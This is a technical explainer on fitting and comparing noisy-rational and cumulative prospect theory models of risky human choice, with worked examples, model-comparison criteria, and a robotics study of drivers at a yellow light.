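# Noisy-rational and risk-aware models of human choice: how they are fitted and compared on observed behaviour

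## The two models of choice

A model of risky choice predicts which of several options a person will take when the result depends partly on chance. Economists and psychologists use such models to describe how people bet, insure and invest, and roboticists use them to help a machine anticipate what the person working beside it will do. In a noisy-rational model, people try to choose the option with the highest average reward but make random errors. In a risk-aware model, people systematically distort the rewards and probabilities, and also make random errors. These distortions are usually described by cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) still describes it as a central model in behavioural decision theory.

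Both models start from the same description of the problem. A person faces a set of options. Each option a can end in one of K outcomes, and outcome k has a known probability pₖ and a known reward Rₖ. The expected reward of the option is the average of its rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

R(a) = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_K R_K

The robotics paper *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are $100 and $104, so a person who cared only about the average would gamble, but most people tend to take the $100.

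### The noisy-rational model

The noisy-rational model turns expected rewards into choice probabilities:

P(a) = exp(θ · R(a)) / Σ exp(θ · R(b)), where the sum runs over every option b, including a

The same formula is called softmax, Boltzmann or logit, and quantal response when applied to games. The rationality coefficient θ is zero or positive and sets how closely choices follow reward.

With two options, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(θ × (R(a) − R(b))), so only the difference in expected reward matters. In the example, that difference is $4. At θ = 0, the person picks at random, with a 50% chance of each option. The probability of taking the gamble is about 60% at θ = 0.1 per dollar, 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 1, and it approaches 100% as θ grows without limit. Because θ depends on the unit of reward, it is a poor measure of how sensible someone is in general. If the experimenter counts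 the same rewards in cents, θ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same predictions.

The gamble gets at least half the choices at every one of these settings. This is the model's main restriction. Kwon and colleagues note in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that no value of θ makes an option with a lower expected reward the most likely choice. Errors become more frequent as the options come closer in value, but if 70% of a group take the $100, the model's closest fit is an even split, at θ = 0.

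In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist McFadden traced the formula to two earlier ideas. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same when more options are added. This implies that each option has a scale value and is chosen with probability proportional to that value. Setting the scale value to exp(θ · R) gives the softmax. Thurstone had proposed in 1927 that a person's liking for each option fluctuates and that the person chooses whichever option they like most at that moment, an idea now called random utility. If the fluctuations are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, random utility yields the logit formula only when that distribution is the one McFadden called Weibull and most statisticians today would call Gumbel. Thurstone assumed normal fluctuations, which lead to the closely related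 probit model.

McFadden also pointed out that random utility can describe either one person whose tastes fluctuate from trial to trial or a group of people with fixed but different tastes. Both can produce identical choice probabilities. When a researcher pools the choices of many people, a low θ may therefore mean that individuals choose carelessly, or that they choose carefully but have different tastes. The researcher can't tell which from the pooled shares.

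Luce's axiom is known to predict choices poorly when some options are near duplicates. Suppose people split evenly between a pony and a bicycle, and a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. One would expect half of them still to choose the pony and the other half to divide between the bicycles. The softmax gives each option a third, because it doesn't account for the similarity between the bicycles. This problem doesn't occur when there are only two options.

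### Cumulative prospect theory

CPT also multiplies the worth of each outcome by a weight and adds up the products. It changes both the worths and the weights.

The worths come from the value function, which measures each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often the person's position before the choice:

v(R) = R^α for gains (R ≥ 0)

v(R) = −λ(−R)^β for losses (R < 0)

With α below 1, each further dollar gained adds less value than the one before. At α = 0.88, the first $100 adds 57.5 units of value and the second adds 48.4. The exponent β does the same for losses, so doubling a loss less than doubles the pain, which makes people more willing to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. The factor λ sets the degree of loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain if α and β are equal.

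Tversky and Kahneman's evidence for the reference point is simple, and I think a sceptical reader would find it hard to explain with a curved utility of money alone.

In one experiment, students stated the prize x that would make an even chance of winning $50 or losing $20 as attractive as an even chance of winning x or losing $50. The median answer was $112, so the median student wanted $62 more in possible gain to accept $30 more in possible loss. When $70 was added to every fixed amount, so that no outcome was a loss, the median student wanted only $29 more in the larger prize to make up for a $30 drop in the smaller one.

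The weights come from a second pair of curves, one for gains and one for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When γ and δ lie somewhat below 1, low probabilities gain weight and moderate and high ones lose it. At the 1992 values of γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, the curves give these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
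|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 0.261 | 0.257 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 80% | 0.607 | 0.669 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

Raising the probability of a gain from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, several times what one percentage point adds in the middle of the scale.

When an option has more than one gain or more than one loss, CPT applies the curves to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. The weight of a loss is w⁻ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the chance of doing strictly worse.

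Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. The player receives the number shown, in dollars, if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.167. With the 1992 parameter values, the $6 prize gets a weight of w⁺(1/6) = 0.239, the $4 prize w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) = 0.097, and the $2 prize 0.085. Among the losses, $5 gets 0.231, $3 gets 0.119 and $1 gets 0.105. The largest gain and the largest loss therefore get more weight than their probability, and the other outcomes get less. The game pays 50 cents on average, but with loss aversion its CPT value is about −1.4, so the theory predicts that a typical player would decline it.

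Using cumulative probabilities corrects a flaw in the original prospect theory of 1979, which weighted each probability separately. For example, if a gamble has ten equally likely prizes between $100 and $109, the gains curve gives each 10% chance a weight of 0.186, and the weights sum to 1.86. Separate weighting would therefore value the gamble above a sure $110, even though $110 is more than any of its prizes. The 1979 theory avoided this result by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before they evaluate any, an assumption that cumulative weights make unnecessary.

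Adding up weight times value gives the CPT value of an option, V(a). Tversky and Kahneman's theory stops there: the person prefers the option with the higher V. To predict shares of choices, the risk-aware model puts V through the same softmax:

P(a) = exp(θ · V(a)) / Σ exp(θ · V(b))

### The 1992 parameters

The most widely quoted parameter values come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions at a computer. In each trial, the student saw a gamble and seven sure amounts, and chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, more finely spaced series then narrowed down the sure amount that the student valued the same as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curves to each student separately and reported median values of α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

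The answers showed a fourfold pattern. Students mostly avoided risk when a gain was likely and sought it when a loss was likely. Both tendencies reversed at probabilities of 10% or less, as they do in people who buy lottery tickets and insurance. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern.

The pattern is more reliable than the parameter values. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and emphasized the qualitative results. A simple calculation supports their caution. The median parameters imply that it would take a prize of about $274 to make up for an even chance of losing $100, but the students' median answer was $202. These parameters are a convenient reference case, but a new group of people may well need different ones.

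### The example under both models

For the sure $100, the CPT value is 100^0.88, or about 57.5. For the gamble, $130 has a value of 130^0.88 = 72.5 and its 80% chance has a weight of 0.607, which gives about 44.0. The zero outcome adds nothing. So the noisy-rational model ranks the gamble first, 104 to 100, and CPT ranks the sure thing first, 57.5 to 44.0. At θ = 0.1 the risk-aware model predicts that about 79% of choices go to the $100, where the noisy-rational model predicts about 40%. (The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, since one applies to dollars and the other to units of value.)

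Nearly all of the reversal comes from the weighting of probabilities. With the curved value function and undistorted probabilities, the gamble is still valued slightly higher than the sure option, 58.0 to 57.5. With the weighting curve and a straight value function, the sure option is valued higher, 100 to 79. Loss aversion has no effect because neither option can lead to a loss.

That last claim depends on the reference point. Someone who already thinks of the $100 as theirs sees the gamble as an 80% chance of gaining $30 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The gamble's value is then about −21, compared with zero for keeping the $100, which strengthens the case for the sure option. CPT has no formal rule for setting the reference point, so the researcher has to choose it.

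### One model inside the other

When all five CPT parameters equal 1, the value function becomes v(R) = R and each weighting curve becomes w(p) = p. The differences between cumulative probabilities are then the original probabilities, so V(a) equals R(a) and the risk-aware formula reduces to the noisy-rational one. The noisy-rational model is therefore a special case of the risk-aware model, with one free parameter instead of six. If the fitting procedure finds the best parameters, the risk-aware model can never do worse on the choices used for fitting, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

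Expected utility with noise stands between them. It curves the utility of money but leaves probabilities alone, and applies the softmax to

U(a) = p₁u(R₁) + p₂u(R₂) + … + p_K u(R_K)

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) cites the St. Petersburg paradox, in which people will pay only a modest price for a gamble whose expected reward is infinite, as the classic reason for the curve. A curve can also explain the choice of the $100. If u(R) is a power of R, any exponent below about 0.85 gives the sure $100 the higher expected utility, so this choice alone cannot distinguish expected utility from CPT.

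A second choice can distinguish the two models. Dividing both chances by four turns the choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130 into one between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130. Expected utility must rank the options as before, whatever the utility curve, because the change shrinks the difference in utility without changing its sign. CPT with the 1992 parameter values now favours the chance of $130, which has a value of 18.9, against 16.7 for the chance of $100. If most people take the $100 in the first pair and the chance of $130 in the second, expected utility with noise cannot match both majorities.

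Maurice Allais described reversals of this sort in 1953. In his best-known problem, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. No utility curve is consistent with choosing the sure $1 million first and the 10% chance of $5 million second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment in which 17 of 29 subjects made both of these choices. It also describes an intermediate theory, rank-dependent utility, which adds cumulative weighting to expected utility but has no reference point.

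Researchers often compare several of these models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which studies choices by language models, uses one free parameter for expected value, two for expected utility, and three or four for versions of prospect theory.

Extra parameters are useful only if they can be estimated from the choices. λ has no effect when every outcome is a gain. When every outcome is a loss, λ and θ both multiply every value, so only their product can be estimated. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares the choices of 360 people with those of language models, therefore drops λ from its main model and gives gains and losses separate noise parameters.

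CPT is only one way to make a model risk-aware. Other models score an option by a risk measure, such as the average of its worst outcomes. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a broad family of these measures with a noisy choice rule much like the softmax.

### The version used in robotics

Kwon and colleagues change standard CPT in one way. They divide each of an option's cumulative weights by the total, so that the weights sum to 1. This has no effect on an option with only gains or only losses, because its weights already sum to 1 (a zero outcome can count on either side). The values in the $100 and $130 example are therefore unaffected.

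When an option mixes gains and losses, however, its weights come from two different curves and need not sum to 1. In the die game they sum to about 0.87. Rescaling such an option moves its value further from zero, which can change a prediction. One example is a choice between a sure $15 and a gamble with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $20. At the 1992 parameters, the gamble has a standard CPT value of 9.9 and the sure $15 has a value of 10.8, so the $15 ranks higher. Rescaling raises the gamble's value to 11.4, which reverses the ranking.

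Kwon and colleagues also let γ and δ take any value from 0 to 1. Some values near 0 produce weighting curves that Tversky and Kahneman's theory excludes, because it requires the weight to rise with the probability. At γ = 0.1, for example, a 1% chance of a prize gets more weight than a 50% chance. Anyone who compares fitted parameters across studies needs to know which version of the model produced them.

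## Fitting and scoring the models

Suppose 100 people choose between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, and 75 of them take the $100. A researcher fits a model to these choices by looking for the parameter values that bring the model's predicted shares closest to the observed shares. Log-likelihood and KL divergence are two common measures of closeness, and for pooled choices they give the same parameter values.

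### Log-likelihood and KL divergence

The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices people actually made. If nₐ people pick option a,

log-likelihood = Σ nₐ ln P(a)

Probabilities are at most 1, so the sum of their logarithms is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. A model that gives each option 50% scores 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3 on the example. A model that gives the sure $100 a probability of 75% scores 75 × ln 0.75 + 25 × ln 0.25 = −56.2, the highest possible score.

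KL divergence works with shares instead of counts. If q(a) is the observed share of people who chose a,

KL(q, P) = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) / P(a))

This is zero when the predicted and observed shares are identical and positive otherwise. The logarithm of the ratio is ln q(a) − ln P(a), so the formula splits into two sums. The first, Σ q(a) ln q(a), is minus the entropy H(q), which measures how evenly people spread their choices over the options. The second, Σ q(a) ln P(a), is the log-likelihood divided by the number of choices. Rearranging gives

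average log-likelihood = −H(q) − KL(q, P)

For the 50% prediction in the example, this gives −0.693 = −0.562 − 0.131. The entropy depends only on what people chose, not on the model, so the parameter values that maximise the log-likelihood also minimise the KL divergence.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, interprets the same relation in terms of message length. If someone uses a model as a code for recording choices, the negative log-likelihood is the length of the message. Entropy is the shortest average length any code can reach, and KL divergence is the extra length from using the wrong model.

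The order of the two distributions matters. In the example, KL(observed, predicted) is 0.131 but KL(predicted, observed) is 0.144, and only the first satisfies the identity. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) correctly defines the divergence as a model's excess prediction error, but its formula reverses the two distributions.

Both measures become infinitely bad if a model gives zero probability to an option that even one person chose, so they can't be used for a model without noise. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, therefore used hit rate, the percentage of people who chose the predicted option, to fit a version of prospect theory in which people always choose the option with the highest value. They tried 320,000 combinations of parameter values on a grid.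 Hit rate is easy to understand, but it ignores the probability the model gives each choice.

Some researchers minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed shares, as in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Squared error penalises a five-point difference equally anywhere on the scale, whereas KL divergence penalises it more near 0% or 100%. For example, the KL divergence is 0.005 when the model predicts 50% and the observed share is 55%, but 0.033 when it predicts 94% and the observed share is 99%.

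### Where the noisy-rational fit gets stuck

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values with the highest log-likelihood. The noisy-rational model has one parameter, θ, and the slope of its log-likelihood is a sum over the observed choices. Each term is the expected reward of the option the person chose minus the average expected reward that the model predicts at the current θ.

As θ rises, the model puts more probability on the better options, so its predicted average reward rises and the slope of the log-likelihood falls. The log-likelihood is therefore concave in θ, which Yang and colleagues prove by showing that its second derivative is never positive. Because a concave function can't have two separate peaks, a simple uphill search will find the best θ.

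It also shows when the fit gets stuck. At θ = 0, the model chooses at random, and its predicted average is the plain average over the options. If the options people chose have an average expected reward no higher than this, the slope at θ = 0 is zero or negative, and it can't become positive later. The best θ is then 0. (If all options have the same expected reward, θ makes no difference and every value fits equally well.)

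In the example, the chosen options have an average expected reward of 0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $104 = $101, which is less than the $102 average from random choice. The best noisy-rational description of these 100 people is therefore that they chose at random, even though three quarters of them chose the same option.

A θ of −0.275 per dollar would match the 75% exactly, but it would also imply that people prefer a sure $10 to a sure $20. Yang and colleagues, like Kwon and colleagues, require θ to be at least zero.

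With two options, the cost of getting stuck is easy to calculate. Let p be the share who choose the worse option, and suppose that p is above one half. The noisy-rational model can give that option at most 50%. KL divergence falls as the prediction moves up towards p, so the best the model can do is stop at 50%, where

KL = ln 2 − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of a split between p and 1 − p. The bound grows slowly at first:

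| Share choosing the worse option | Lowest possible noisy-rational KL |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.131 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0.693 |

A small majority for the worse option is thus weak evidence against the model, and the evidence gets stronger as the majority grows. If the majority chooses the better of two options, a model with θ fitted to that problem alone can match any share below 100%. With three or more options, the model can fail to match the observed shares even when people mostly choose well, because a single θ must fit the odds between every pair of options.

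Fitting one θ to several problems can also push KL above the bound. Suppose a second 100 people choose between options whose expected rewards differ by $10, and 80 take the better one. The best θ for both problems together is about 0.07. The model then predicts that 43% will take the sure $100 in the first problem, where 75% did, and that 67% will take the better option in the second, where 80% did. Compared with fitting each problem separately, KL rises from 0.131 to 0.213 in the first problem and from zero to 0.041 in the second.

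### Fitting the risk-aware model

The risk-aware model can fit the example exactly. With the 1992 parameter values, the sure $100 is worth 13.5 units more than the gamble. The odds of choosing the $100 are exp(13.5 × θ), which equal 3 to 1 when θ = ln 3 / 13.5, or about 0.081. The predicted share is then 75%, and KL is zero.

Only θ was free here. If the researcher also estimates the value function and the weighting curves, the log-likelihood may not be concave, and an uphill search may stop at a local maximum below the highest one. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* ran each fit from 20 starting points and kept the best result. For its full prospect-theory model, it also started from the solutions of simpler models. This is a sensible precaution because a search that starts from a simpler model's best fit and only moves uphill cannot end with a lower likelihood.

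A parametric bootstrap provided the uncertainty estimates. It simulated 1,000 data sets from the fitted model, refitted the model to each one, and took the middle 95% of the resulting parameter values as the uncertainty range.

Kwon and colleagues used Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which produces a collection of plausible parameter settings instead of a single best one. In its simplest form, the procedure works like this:

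1. Start from some parameter setting and propose a small random change.
2. If the change raises the likelihood, accept it.
3. If the change lowers the likelihood, accept it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. Otherwise stay put.
4. Repeat many times.

In a long run, the procedure spends time at each setting in proportion to its likelihood. (A researcher who considers some settings more plausible in advance multiplies the likelihood by a prior probability.) In the example, moving from θ = 0.081 to θ = 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.57, so the procedure would accept the move with probability exp(−0.57), or 56%. With 1,000 people and the same 75% share, the drop would be ten times as large and the probability only 0.3%. More data therefore narrows the range of settings in the sample.

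These samples describe uncertainty about the parameters, but they are easy to mistake for independent observations of people. Kwon and colleagues drew 30 samples. In an online study with 50 participants, their test of the difference between the models has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 samples and not the 50 people. A researcher could draw 3,000 samples from the same 50 answers and get a much smaller p-value without learning anything more about how people choose.

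### Why log KL exaggerates small differences

Kwon and colleagues report the logarithm of the KL divergence. This is convenient when values differ by factors of a thousand, but it gives a lot of weight to tiny improvements in fits that are already good. Three values of θ in the risk-aware model show the effect on the example:

| θ | Predicted share for the $100 | KL | ln KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 79.4% | 0.0057 | −5.2 |
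| 0.080 | 74.7% | 0.00003 | −10.4 |
| 0.081 | 74.9% | 0.000002 | −13.3 |

Between the last two rows, the prediction changes by about a quarter of a percentage point and ln KL falls by almost three units. The noisy-rational model has a KL of 0.131, so its ln KL is −2.0. Moving from that model to θ = 0.1 removes nearly all of the misfit, but lowers ln KL only about as much as moving from 0.080 to 0.081. Because an exact match has an ln KL of minus infinity, an average of ln KL over parameter samples can depend heavily on how close a few of them happen to come to an exact match.

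All three fits in the table are about as good as anyone could expect from a correct model. Even if a model had the true probabilities, 100 people would not split in exactly those proportions, and with two options this sampling error would produce an average KL divergence of about 1/(2 × 100), or 0.005. The ordinary log-likelihoods are also close, with the worst only 0.57 below the best over all 100 choices.

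### One proportion, six parameters

A KL of zero is weak evidence for cumulative prospect theory here, because the full risk-aware model could have matched almost any result. If 75 people had taken the gamble instead, the model could have fitted that share too, with all five CPT parameters set to 1. Many combinations of its six parameters reproduce a single proportion, so telling them apart requires comparing their predictions for other choices.

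The earlier pair with both winning chances divided by four, a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130, is a useful second case. The following settings all give exactly 75% for the sure $100 in the original choice:

| α | γ | Fitted θ | Predicted share for the 20% chance of $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.081 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.052 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 43% |

The first row uses the 1992 values. The last row leaves probabilities undistorted, so it is expected utility with noise. Any utility curve that fits the first choice would give the same prediction of 43%, because dividing the chances by four also divides the utility difference by four, which lowers the odds from 3 to the fourth root of 3. The noisy-rational model, still at θ = 0, predicts 50%.

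This is a real test because the second choice played no part in the fitting, but it's not a very powerful one. With another 100 people, the standard error of the observed share is about five percentage points, which is just about small enough to separate 54% from 43%. Separating 54% from 50% by two standard errors would take around 500 people, and a researcher would do better to look for gambles on which the models disagree more.

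Another option is to fix the CPT curves at published values before looking at the data. The risk-aware model then has one free parameter, like the noisy-rational model, and could have failed to fit. If most people had taken the gamble, the best-fitting θ would have been 0 for the risk-aware model instead of the noisy-rational one. Its fit to the 75% is therefore modest evidence in its favour. But expected utility with its exponent fixed at 0.5 would have fitted equally well, so this isn't evidence for CPT in particular.

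### Penalties for flexibility

When the parameters are free, researchers often add a penalty for each one. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both do this. With k free parameters and n choices,

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k ln n

Lower values are better. BIC has the larger penalty once n reaches 8. For the example, the results are:

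| | Noisy-rational | Risk-aware, six free parameters | Risk-aware, only θ free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −69.3 | −56.2 | −56.2 |
| AIC | 140.6 | 124.5 | 114.5 |
| BIC | 143.2 | 140.1 | 117.1 |

The six-parameter model scores better than the noisy-rational one on both AIC and BIC, but this result depends on the size of the group. With the same 75% share, the noisy-rational model would score better on AIC if there were only 36 people, and on BIC even if there were 84.

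These scores show that random choice describes the group poorly. But a model that simply records the 75% share would match the scores in the last column, so they don't show that people distort probabilities.

Counting parameters is also a crude way to measure flexibility. In this example, AIC and BIC penalize the model for λ, β and δ, even though these parameters have no effect because nobody can lose money. Minimum description length, which Cueva recommends, measures flexibility directly. It finds the highest likelihood the model could reach on each data set the experiment could have produced, sums these likelihoods, and adds the logarithm of the sum to the negative log-likelihood as a penalty.

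For 100 choices in the single $100/$130 problem, this penalty is about 2.0 for the noisy-rational model and 2.6 for the full risk-aware model. On the same scale, the AIC penalties are 1 and 6. The six-parameter model is only slightly more flexible here because the models have only one choice share to match, and the noisy-rational model can already match half the possible values. On a varied set of gambles, the extra parameters would add much more flexibility.

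Cueva tested the criteria on simulated data from expected utility and dual theory, which have two parameters each. Dual theory combines a straight utility function with a weighting curve. For each of 50 gambles, a simulated person stated the sure amount they valued equally, and Cueva generated 10,000 such data sets per theory. When dual theory had generated the data, every criterion identified it at least 99% of the time. When expected utility had generated it, AIC and BIC identified the correct theory only 48% of the time, while minimum description length did so 99% of the time. The two parameters of the weighting curve change its shape in different ways, whereas the two utility parameters have largely the same effect. Dual theory could therefore often fit noisy expected-utility data better than expected utility could.

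Fudenberg and colleagues measured flexibility differently. They fitted a three-parameter version of CPT to the average sure amounts people had stated for 25 gambles, and then to randomly generated answers constrained only by simple rules, such as that a higher chance of the larger prize never makes a gamble worth less. They scored each fit by how much of the avoidable error in expected-value predictions it removed. CPT removed 95% of this error on the real data and an average of 71% on the generated data. The high score on the real data is still meaningful, but much of it comes from CPT's ability to fit most orderly patterns.

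Their comparison of simpler versions supports probability weighting more strongly. A version with only a two-parameter weighting curve removed 91% of the avoidable error on the real data and 51% on the made-up data, while one with only a curved utility function removed 18% and 19%. The weighting curve seems to capture something in people's answers that a curved utility of money does not, at least for these gambles.

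The number of parameters is also a poor guide to a model's flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites restrictiveness scores for versions of CPT and a rival theory that range from 0.28 to 0.92, where 1 is the least flexible. Versions with the same number of parameters have widely different scores.

### Held-out choices

The other common safeguard is to test a model on choices that were not used to fit it. In ten-fold cross-validation, which Fudenberg and colleagues used, the researcher divides the data at random into ten groups, fits the model to nine and scores its predictions for the tenth. The researcher repeats this so that each group is held out once, then averages the ten scores.

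What the researcher holds out determines what the test measures. If the data are 100 answers to the $100/$130 question, a random tenth contains more answers to the same question, and the risk-aware model will predict about 75% for them whether or not its parameters make sense. Holding out people tests whether the sample was large enough, and holding out gambles tests whether the model can predict a new choice. Kwon and colleagues ran the second, harder kind of test in a maze experiment, where they fitted each player's parameters on one maze and scored them on another. In their cup-stacking study, they fitted and scored both models on the same observed shares.

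They acknowledged that the risk-aware model could overfit with too little data, and pointed out that both models had learned from the same amount. This only partly addresses the concern, because a more flexible model can fit more of the noise in the same data set.

Cross-validation can also pick the wrong model. Cueva compared one-parameter versions of expected utility and dual theory in simulated experiments. When all payoffs lay in a narrow range, cross-validation correctly chose expected utility in 56% of simulations and dual theory in 97%. When all probabilities lay between 32% and 42%, it correctly chose dual theory in only 49% and expected utility in 99%. Narrow payoffs contain little information about the utility curve, so its estimate varies a lot with the noise and predicts badly even when the theory is true. Narrow probabilities cause the same problem for the weighting curve. Using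 gambles with a wide range of both payoffs and probabilities largely solved the problem, and cross-validation was then right 97% of the time for either theory.

### Opposite groups that look random

All of these methods can mislead when the researcher pools people who differ. Suppose 50 people always take the sure option and 50 always gamble, and each faces ten choices like the $100/$130 one. The pooled share of gambles is 50%. The noisy-rational model fits this share perfectly (KL = 0) with θ = 0, so people appear to choose at random, even though each of the 1,000 choices could be predicted from the same person's other choices.

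KL divergence can't reveal the problem because it excludes entropy, which reflects the disagreement between the groups. The random model's log-likelihood for all 1,000 choices is 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693. A model with two equally common types of person assigns a probability of one half to each person's full set of ten choices, so its log-likelihood for the 100 people is 100 × ln 0.5 = −69. If each person had chosen only once, both models would score −69, so detecting types requires repeated choices by the same people.

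The 75% in the original example is just as ambiguous, since it could come from individuals whose choices vary or from fixed differences between people. The distinction matters a great deal for a machine that works with the same person all day, but hardly matters for predicting what a stranger will do.

Pooling can also misrepresent how choices respond to reward. Suppose half of a group always picks the option with the higher expected reward and the other half picks at random. Then 75% of the group will choose the better option, whether its advantage is $4 or $10. A single θ fitted to the $4 case would be 0.275, which predicts 94% in the $10 case.

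### Loss aversion and noise

It can also be impossible to estimate the parameters separately from one person's choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that softmax choices depend on θ only through its product with differences in value. If the researcher knows the values and they differ, the choices determine θ. In the risk-aware model, the values depend on unknown parameters, and changes in some of these can offset changes in θ. At θ = 0, every option is equally likely whatever the other parameters are, so the choices provide no information about them.

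The clearest case is again choices in which every outcome is a loss, because they determine only the product of λ and θ. If 75% of people choose an 80% chance of losing $130 over losing $100 for certain, and the other parameters are at their 1992 values, any λ and θ whose product is about 0.121 will fit perfectly.

Those settings agree about every other choice between pure losses, but not about gambles that mix gains and losses. The last column below gives the predicted share who would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, when the alternative is to do nothing:

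| λ | θ | Share gambling on pure losses | Share accepting the mixed gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 75% | 77% |
| 2.25 | 0.054 | 75% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 75% | 24% |

No number of additional all-loss choices would help to decide between these rows, whereas a modest number of mixed gambles would.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* provides an example, using gambles that contained only gains or only losses. With the standard λ and θ, the fits for several language models ended with both parameters at 1,000, the highest value allowed. For the human participants, the standard version gave a value-function exponent of 0.04 and a weighting parameter of 0.13, which would mean extreme distortion. The alternative version, with separate noise parameters for gains and losses, gave 0.87 and 0.79. The two versions fitted about equally well, even though their estimates for the same people were very different.

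Adding all-gain choices to all-loss choices doesn't fully solve this. The all-gain choices determine θ, which makes it possible to estimate λ, but the estimate may reflect noise instead of loss aversion. If someone chooses more consistently among losses than among gains, fitting a single θ to both will give a λ above 1. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* therefore treats λ as a measure of loss aversion only in mixed gambles.

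## Drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues first compared the two models in a driving scenario. A driver returning a rental car approaches a yellow light. If the driver accelerates and the light turns red, they get a $500 ticket. If they stop, they return the car late and pay a late fee. An autonomous car waiting to turn left across the driver's path has to predict whether the driver will stop.

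Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people in the United States the question through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person answered several versions. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%, and people had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked. The information about that chance also varied. In one version, people read only that the light would turn red "with some probability". In another, they read that 19 of the 380 earlier cars that accelerated had met a red light, which works out to 5%. In a third, they read the percentage itself.

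The two risk levels came in random order, but the timed questions always came before the untimed ones, and the questions with less information always came before those with more. The effects of time pressure and information therefore can't be separated from the effect of practice.

### What people chose

More people stopped than accelerated in every condition. A 2021 version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues shows the results for the eight conditions in which people had information about the risk. Between 55% and 80% of people stopped. (55% is not a possible share of 30 people, but 16 out of 29 would give it, so perhaps one person ran out of time.)

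Stopping had the higher expected reward when the light had a 95% chance of turning red. Most people still stopped when the chance was 5%, even though accelerating then had the higher expected reward. The paper's introduction describes the opposite mistake, in which a driver takes too much risk and tries to beat the light.

Kwon and colleagues also asked about situations in which one option, such as accelerating, had a much higher expected reward than the other. People chose the better option in 93% of these trials, which suggests that they understood the task, paid attention, and did not just stop at every yellow light.

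### How a 5% chance becomes 11%

Cumulative prospect theory can explain the caution because it gives unlikely losses extra weight. With the 1992 value of δ = 0.69, the weight of a 5% chance of a loss is

w⁻(0.05) = 0.05^0.69 / (0.05^0.69 + 0.95^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.127 / 1.136 = 0.111

The ticket therefore counts as if its probability were about 11%. Whether this makes a driver stop depends on the late fee, which the paper's text does not include. Readers can't recompute the expected rewards from the text alone, but they can work out which fees would fit the results.

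Accelerating costs an average of 5% × $500 = $25 at low risk and $475 at high risk. Accelerating is better in the first case and stopping in the second only if the fee is between $25 and $475. The table shows how high the fee must be before each model ranks accelerating first:

| Model | 5% chance of red | 95% chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $25 | $475 |
| CPT, reference point is paying nothing | $41 | $416 |
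| CPT, reference point is paying the late fee | $106 | $477 |

The first CPT row treats both the ticket and the late fee as losses. The 1992 parameters then explain stopping at low risk only if the late fee was between $25 and $41. The range is narrow because the two CPT curves shift the threshold in opposite directions. The weighting curve alone would raise it to $56, but the value function makes a $500 loss feel less bad per dollar than a small one, which alone would lower the threshold to $17.

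These thresholds are close to what Tversky and Kahneman observed. Their median student valued a 5% chance of losing $100 at −$8 and a 95% chance at −$84. Five times those amounts would be $40 and $420.

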